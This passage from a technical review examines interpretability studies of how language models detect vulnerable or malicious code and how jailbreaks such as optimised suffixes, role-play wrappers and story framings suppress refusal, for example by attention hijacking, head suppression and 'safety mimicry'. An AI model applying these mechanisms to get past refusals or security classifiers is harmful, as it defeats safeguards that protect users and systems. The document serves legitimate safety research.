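One of the earlier toy classifiers had no danger feature and detected only signs of safety. In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) proposed that Gemma 2 2B, a small general-purpose model, works in roughly this way. They tested it on classifying 472 C and C++ functions, half of which had security flaws. Unlike the harm in malware, these flaws are usually accidental, but the task is still to classify code as dangerous or safe.

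They scored each attention head by how sharply it focused on particular tokens:

importance = (peak attention on vulnerable code − peak attention on safe code) + 0.5 × (entropy on safe code − entropy on vulnerable code)

Entropy is high when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. The five top-ranked heads all had negative scores, between −0.41 and −0.49, which means they focused more sharply on safe code. Al Atiiq and colleagues call them safety detectors. In their account, the model mainly detects signs of safe code, such as boundary checks, and labels code "vulnerable" when it finds none, which they call detection by absence.

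They predict that an attacker could fool such a model by adding checks that do nothing, a method they call safety mimicry, but they didn't test it.

If a classifier detects danger by the absence of safety signs, that affects what we can conclude from a rescue. The table compares the earlier toy classifier, here called the absence model, with a danger model. Both subtract 1.5 for every sign of safety. The absence model starts at 3, while the danger model starts at −1 and adds 4 for dangerous code.

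| Input | Absence model | Absence model without safety heads | Danger model | Danger model without safety heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous seed, no checks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dangerous variant, three useless checks | −1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Harmless code, three checks | −1.5 | 3 | −5.5 | −1 |

The two models have identical margins on the seed and the variant, both before and after the safety heads are removed. A researcher who tested only those inputs would conclude for both models that removing the heads had uncovered evidence of danger. The harmless code distinguishes the models, because the absence model classifies it as dangerous too once the heads are removed.

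The two models also predict that different rewrites will work. Under the absence model, hiding a dangerous command wouldn't help, because the classifier doesn't use the command as evidence. An encoding that garbled the signs of safety would even raise the margin. Fetterman's `iwr` alias adds no safety check, so under this model it could fool the classifier only if the alias itself counted as a sign of a harmless script.

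The researchers' own ablations cast doubt on the claim that Gemma identifies vulnerable code by the absence of safety signals. If L0-H2, one of the five supposed safety detectors, detected safety, removing it should have made safe code look vulnerable. Removing it instead lowered accuracy on vulnerable code from 100% to 61.5% and left accuracy on safe code at 95.1%.

Al Atiiq and colleagues also found 20 neurons in Layer 7 that were more active on vulnerable code. Removing them cut accuracy on vulnerable code to 50.6%, again with little effect on safe code. When the researchers replaced all of Layer 11's activity with its average, the model recognised only 6% of the vulnerable functions but 65% of the safe ones. They interpret this to mean that Layer 11 actively signals a flaw, and that the model's default is "safe" or neutral. This is hard to reconcile with a model that answers "vulnerable"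 by default.

The reported percentages are consistent with an ablation test on 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions, all of which Gemma had originally labelled correctly. If those were all its correct answers among the 472 functions, Gemma had identified only 35% of the vulnerable functions but 94% of the safe ones. A model that treated missing safety checks as a sign of danger should have wrongly flagged more safe functions as vulnerable.

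The head scores may partly reflect length. The researchers counted between 25,000 and 220,000 active entries per layer for vulnerable functions but only 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. Each token's vector has 2,304 entries, so the counts must cover many tokens, and the vulnerable functions were probably longer. A head that spreads its attention evenly has higher entropy on longer text. If the vulnerable functions were 2.7 times as long, such a head would score about −0.5 (using natural logarithms) without detecting anything about safety.

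Gemma therefore seems to use positive evidence of vulnerability, and a rewrite could erase that evidence or change how the model uses it. Gemma may also use signs of safety, and testing rewrites that imitate those signs would show how much they matter.

### Neurons for and against "malicious"

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, found signals in both directions when models classified real malware. They used 1,500 malicious and 1,500 harmless packages from PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Fetterman compared with Foundation-Sec.

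The researchers looked for MLP neurons that facilitate or inhibit malware detection, then changed their activity to test their effect. Strengthening the facilitating neurons while suppressing the inhibiting ones could improve accuracy. Doing the reverse pushed predictions towards a single class. The size and consistency of these effects varied greatly between models, and each model represented malware differently in its MLPs.

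The gain in accuracy is more informative than the collapse towards one class, because any strong push on the margin could cause a collapse, whether or not the neurons distinguish malicious packages from harmless ones. On a balanced set, a general push towards "malicious" would usually raise accuracy on malicious packages and lower it on harmless ones, although it could still improve total accuracy if the original threshold was badly placed.

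If a classifier has facilitating neurons, which support a "malicious" verdict, and inhibiting neurons, which oppose it, a rewrite could flip the verdict in two ways. It could silence the facilitating neurons, which would suggest erasure if no other part of the model still carried the evidence. Or it could leave them active and excite the inhibiting neurons, which would be rerouting. Comparing the activity of both groups on a seed and its variant would help show which had happened. Silencing the inhibiting neurons on the missed variant, and on a harmless script with the same rewrite, would then test whether the classifier could still use the remaining evidence to tell the two scripts apart.

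## Intervention evidence from chat models that refuse

Many intervention experiments on successful rewrites use chat models, where refusal takes the place of the malicious verdict. Just before a chat model responds, it scores words that could begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", or an answer, such as "Sure". The difference between these scores works much like a classifier's margin.

### How far refusal resembles a verdict

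A chat model's refusal depends on whether it recognizes a request as harmful and on what it has learned to do with harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which suggests that rewriting a request can make refusal less likely without weakening the model's recognition of harm. A classifier has less room for this because its only task is to label the input. Obfuscation may therefore reroute evidence of harm more often in chat models than in classifiers.

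A chat model also tends strongly to continue whatever text it receives. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that exploits this tendency in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. When they set individual attention heads to zero, the attack succeeded more often without some heads, which they call safety heads, and less often without others, which they call continuation heads. In Llama 2, multiplying the output of three safety heads by five lowered the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 16% to 4%. Doing the same to three continuation heads instead raised it to 64%.

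These results fit outweighing, but a classifier that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" has no obvious equivalent of the continuation heads. To test whether the safety heads recognise harm or carry out the refusal, Deng and colleagues also asked each model to answer harmful requests with an accepting word and harmless ones with a refusing word. The heads behaved differently in the two models.

Refusals are also harder to count than labels. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) first counted them by searching for typical refusal phrases, and by this method Gemma 2 9B refused 53% of 520 plain harmful requests. On 257 of the same requests, a language-model judge counted 99% as refused. If both figures were right, the model would have refused only about 20 of the other 263 requests, so the counting method almost certainly explains most of the gap.

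### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

Yin, Han and Li (2026) make the most direct claim that evidence survives a jailbreak, in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They studied Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B with several kinds of attack, including optimised suffixes and repeated rewording. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked version. About 10,000 attacks yielded 176 such pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

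The experiments began with a refusal direction, r, which is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured in a middle layer at the end of the instruction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises earlier work in which removing such a direction suppressed refusals and adding it made a model refuse harmless requests.

To find out which earlier heads feed this direction, Yin and colleagues projected it backwards through the heads' weights. If a head turns an input x into Wx, then

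(Wx) · r = x · (Wᵀr)

so Wᵀr is the direction in the input that produces r in the output. Suppose a head doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone, and r is (0.6, 0.8). Then Wᵀr is (1.2, 0.8). For the input (1, 2), the output is (2, 2), and both sides of the equation equal 2.8. Repeating this step layer by layer gives every earlier head its own direction, and a head's score is how far its output points along that direction.

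The projection is approximate, so an early head's score is only a rough guide to its effect on refusal. As written, it passes r back through the heads alone, leaving out the MLPs and the residual stream's direct path, which carries every input forward unchanged. Including the direct path would make the direction in the example (1.8, 1.6).

Yin and colleagues then compared each head's scores on different kinds of input, using the overlap between two distributions p₁ and p₂:

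overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. For example, if 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones get a high score, and the rest get a low score, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

They kept heads whose overlap between harmful and harmless requests was below 0.5. If a head's overlap between plain and attacked requests was also below 0.5, they classified it by whether its average score fell or rose under attack.

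| Heads that separate harmful from harmless requests | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scores under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Lower scores under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Higher scores under attack | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the heads with lower scores were in the first four layers, and most of the heads with higher scores were in layers 5 to 12. Yin and colleagues call the heads with lower scores "adversarially compromised" and those with higher scores "safety-aligned".

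The group sizes depend heavily on the cut-off. In Llama 3, a cut-off of 0.4 gives 7 suppressed heads and 8 strengthened ones, while 0.6 gives 45 and 51. The two groups are about the same size at nearly every cut-off, which would also happen if attacks disturbed the heads at random. The groups' different locations in the model are better evidence that they have different roles.

An intervention gives stronger support for the role of the early heads. On plain harmful requests, Yin and colleagues pushed the suppressed heads' outputs against their refusal-related directions. Pushing eight heads raised the share of requests that Llama 3 answered from about 0% to 95%, and raised Llama 2's share to 82%. Pushing 20 or 21 random heads the same way raised the share only to 4% in Llama 3 and 10% in Llama 2. In Llama 3 70B, pushing eight heads had almost no effect, and reaching 97% took about 40.

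Suppressing a few early heads is therefore enough to stop these models refusing, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may work differently. A more direct test would restore those heads' original activity during a successful attack and check whether the model refuses again. Even if it did, the test wouldn't show whether the attack had erased the evidence of harm or changed how the model used it. The heads act so early that suppressing them might prevent later layers from forming that evidence, as might have happened with head L1H29 in Llama Guard 2.

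### Whether the surviving activity tracks harm

Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks bypass the model's safety features without eliminating them, but their measurements show that part of the activity disappears. The table gives the average size of the heads' activity along the refusal direction in the middle layers.

| Model | Plain harmful request | Successful attack | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
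| Llama 2 7B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0045 | 0.0040 | 89% |

Even the remaining share may not be evidence of harm, because the average uses absolute values. Two heads that each contribute 0.3 towards refusal have an average of 0.3, and so do two heads that contribute 0.3 and −0.3, although their effects cancel. The comparison also lacks harmless requests, so it doesn't show how much activity an ordinary prompt would produce.

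Suppressing the strengthened heads during an attack lowered the average by another 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3. These heads contribute to the surviving activity, but most of it remained without them.

A further experiment casts doubt on what the strengthened heads detect. Yin and colleagues split each head's score into contributions from the original request and from the text the attack added, measured in standard deviations from the average for harmless inputs. The request contributed almost nothing in either the suppressed or the strengthened heads, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The added text contributed about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and +1.5 in the strengthened ones.

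Yin and colleagues take this to explain how the safety signal persists. But if the activity comes from the attack's own text, the strengthened heads may be detecting the attack instead of preserving evidence that the request is harmful. Internal states can contain signs of both the attack and the harmful request. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), for instance, trains a classifier on internal states to tell jailbreaks from benign prompts, but the classifier could do this by recognising the attack alone. Testing harmless requests in the same attack templates would help distinguish the two explanations.

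The team also built a detector from the heads' activity along the refusal direction. On Llama 3 8B, its weighted average F1 score across ten datasets was 0.888, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a dedicated guard model. The detector wasn't trained, but the team used labelled data to choose its threshold and how many components to average.

That score is weaker evidence than it seems that the danger signal survives attacks. The Llama 3 version averages the 875 highest readings from 1,055 components, so it doesn't isolate the strengthened heads or even the larger group that the attacks barely changed. Most of the ten datasets contain ordinary harmful prompts. On two of the three attack datasets, Llama 3's refusals scored about 0.89, so many of those attacks hadn't stopped the model from refusing.

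Gemma 2 2B is a better test because its refusals scored only 0.27 on SALAD-Bench, a dataset of attacks, while the detector scored 0.976. The model's internal state clearly differed between the attacks and the harmless prompts, but this difference can be attributed to harm only if the harmless prompts otherwise resembled the attacks. On a separate set of harmless prompts chosen to look alarming, the Llama 3 detector wrongly flagged 58%, so that detector reacts to more than actual harm.

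Using refusal as a proxy for harm is also a problem. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal and harm directions were almost perpendicular in Llama 2, so activity along one is weak evidence about the other. Refusal may not even have a single direction, since *Minionese* describes later work that found families of directions that can each control it. The analysis of suppressed and strengthened heads also omits the MLPs, which Fetterman believes caused the PowerShell misses.

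The results are most consistent with attacks weakening some refusal-related activity and leaving some in place. How much evidence of harm survives is still unclear.

### Suffixes that dominate attention

A suffix in a chat model can affect only the positions after it. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* tested which of those positions matter, mainly in Gemma 2 2B with 1,200 optimised suffixes. When the researchers left the suffix in the prompt but blocked attention from it to the template tokens just before the answer, nearly every previously successful attack failed.

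In the reverse experiment, copying the attention output at those template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one with the same request usually made the failed attack succeed. The route from suffix to template tokens is therefore necessary for these attacks and mostly sufficient.

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, the researchers used

share of T = (Y_T · Y) / (Y · Y)

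where Y is the total attention output at the last template token and Y_T is the part that comes from a set of tokens T. The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. If the request contributes (1, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 4), the total is (4, 4). The request's share is 4/32, or 12.5%, and the suffix's is 28/32, or 87.5%.

In some layers of Gemma, almost all of the output came from the suffix rather than the request. Optimised suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks. In one layer, a suffix's average share correlated at 0.55 with the proportion of harmful requests it worked on.

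These results support rerouting at the request's tokens, where the evidence of danger remains, and erasure at the final position, where the model chooses its first word. The suffix largely stops attention heads from copying the evidence from the request to the final position. Blocking the suffix's influence usually restores the refusal, so the model can still use that evidence.

A general bias towards refusing probably doesn't explain the rescue. In another experiment, the researchers took the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their size. The attacks' success rate fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma, 16% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B, while scores on two tests of general ability fell by only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

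The shares measure only how much the suffix contributes, so they can't show whether it just displaces the request or also adds a signal for answering. The researchers leave the directions of these contributions and the role of the MLPs to future work.

Attention shares also don't determine the verdict by themselves. More universal suffixes had larger shares even among attacks that ended in refusal. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that harmful wrappers, the text surrounding a request, received equal attention whether or not the model complied. Completely removing selected heads still reduced compliance, which suggests that what the heads copy matters more than how much attention the wrapper receives.

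### Different attacks, different outcomes

*JailbreakScope*, which He, Wang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2026, combines readings of the whole internal state with measurements of individual components. It covers seven attacks and five Llama and Vicuna models. The researchers trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then applied them to the last token of each attack prompt.

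In the early layers, the probes classified most attacks as safe. By the last layer of Llama 2 7B, they classified PAIR and AutoDAN, which search for a wording that works, as harmful. They still classified DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon as safe in that layer. These three attacks present the request as part of a story or another task.

He and colleagues also identified the head that contributed most to refusal words and the head that contributed most to answering words. The table shows each head's activity in Llama 2 7B, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's level on plain harmful prompts and the answering head's level on plain harmless ones. The last column describes the paper's examples, which may not be typical of each attack.

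| Attack | Refusal head | Answering head | What the model favours as its first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 1.00 | 0.98 | An answer, with refusal words also ranked highly |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | An answer |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 | An answer |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 | A refusal |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 | A refusal |

The optimised suffix fits outweighing, because the refusal head is fully active but the model still favours answering. This conflicts with the paper's summary that every attack suppresses the refusal head. DeepInception better fits erasure at the final position, because the refusal head is almost inactive and the probe detects no harm. But the probe might be reacting to the story format, since its training data contained no harmless stories of the same kind.

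PAIR and AutoDAN are less informative about flipped verdicts. In the examples, the model was still about to refuse when the researchers took their readings, and AutoDAN's harmful answer came only after an initial refusal. Evidence of harm should be present before a refusal, so finding it there doesn't show that it remains when the verdict flips.

Across the five models, attacks that the probes scored as safer also produced larger shifts in these heads, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the researchers used the probes' directions to choose the words for identifying and scoring the heads. They also measured the heads' contributions but did not change them. They caution that a model may not rely on the distinction a probe finds, so the study mainly suggests where to intervene.

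### Role-play wrappers

As a control that most of this work lacks, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic and form, and placed both in the same role-play wrappers. Each wrapper contains a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer, but leaves the harmful request in plain view. Averaged over four wrappers, refusal rates fell from 41–99% to 0–10%, depending on the model and dataset.

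At each layer, the researchers measured the contrast between harmful and harmless requests as a difference of means. If r is the contrast for plain requests and δ is the contrast for wrapped requests, then

contrast remaining = (δ · r) / (r · r)

For r = (3, 4) and δ = (3, 1), the result is 13/25, or 0.52. A wrapper can lower this number by shrinking the contrast or changing its direction. Here it does both, since δ is 63% as long as r and their cosine similarity is 0.82.

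When the wrapper stopped Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B from refusing, 75% to 80% of the contrast in their late layers remained at the request, but only 9% to 14% remained at the template tokens that introduce the answer. When the models still refused, 26% to 30% remained at the template tokens. The contrast had mostly shrunk, but it had also changed direction.

The model seems to recognise the evidence at the request but largely fail to carry it forward. Chowdhury and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion. Some of the gap follows from the architecture, because instructions after the request can affect the template tokens but not the request tokens. A smaller contrast also doesn't necessarily mean less usable information. If the difference between harmful and harmless requests falls from 1 to 0.1 but the variation within each group shrinks just as much, a probe can separate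 the two groups as well as before.

The contrast could also shrink because harmless requests start to look harmful. Suppose a harmful request has a danger reading of 5 both in plain form and inside a wrapper, while a harmless request's reading rises from 0 to 4 when wrapped. The contrast falls from 5 to 1 even though the harmful request's reading hasn't changed. This is a realistic concern for the red-team wrapper, which describes a simulated attack. When given the wrapper's scenario and instructions without a persona, Llama produced harmful content for 31% of the supposedly harmless requests.

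To test whether the missing contrast matters, the researchers added multiples of it, r − δ, to the template tokens of wrapped harmful requests. At the best layers and strengths, this restored refusal for up to 100% of the requests. But most of the best results used 1.5 to 3 times the missing contrast. If a tenth of the contrast remained, a strength of 1.5 would raise it to 1.45 times its normal level, which might outweigh other signals even if missing evidence hadn't caused the flip. The researchers also chose the layers and strengths on the same requests they used for testing.

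Such a push can be unselective. In a related edit, shifting the template tokens towards their average state when the scenario is absent reduced harmful answers, but raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma.

Copying the activity of individual components gives more specific evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues ran the same request with and without the red-team scenario, keeping the answer instructions but leaving out the persona. In the run with the scenario, they then replaced the output of three Layer 15 heads at the template tokens with the same heads' output from the run without it. Harmful answers fell by 56 percentage points, while replacing random groups of heads from the same layer had no comparable effect. They had chosen the heads before this test, but 230 of the 258 request pairs had appeared in earlier analyses.

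The reverse replacement raised harmful answers by only 20 points, so these heads account for part of the scenario's effect, but not all of it. In a similar test of the answer instructions, replacing the output of one MLP in Layer 10 reduced harmful answers by 33 points, so MLPs also matter. An analysis restricted to attention heads, such as that of Yin and colleagues, would miss this contribution.

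These replacements could work by restoring evidence of harm or by removing activity that makes the model more likely to answer. Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the three heads distinguish instructions to act out a scenario from instructions to analyse it. Copying the heads' activity from "act out" prompts into "analyse" prompts reduced harmful answers by 44 to 59 points. But copying between different wordings of "analyse" also changed the results, so the heads' function remains uncertain.

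The role-play results support rerouting at the request, where the contrast between harmful and harmless requests stays strong. At the template tokens, the results are consistent with partial erasure, outweighing, or a mixture of the two. Measuring the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the template tokens, before and after replacing the heads' output, would help show whether the replacement restores evidence of harm or only removes opposition to it.
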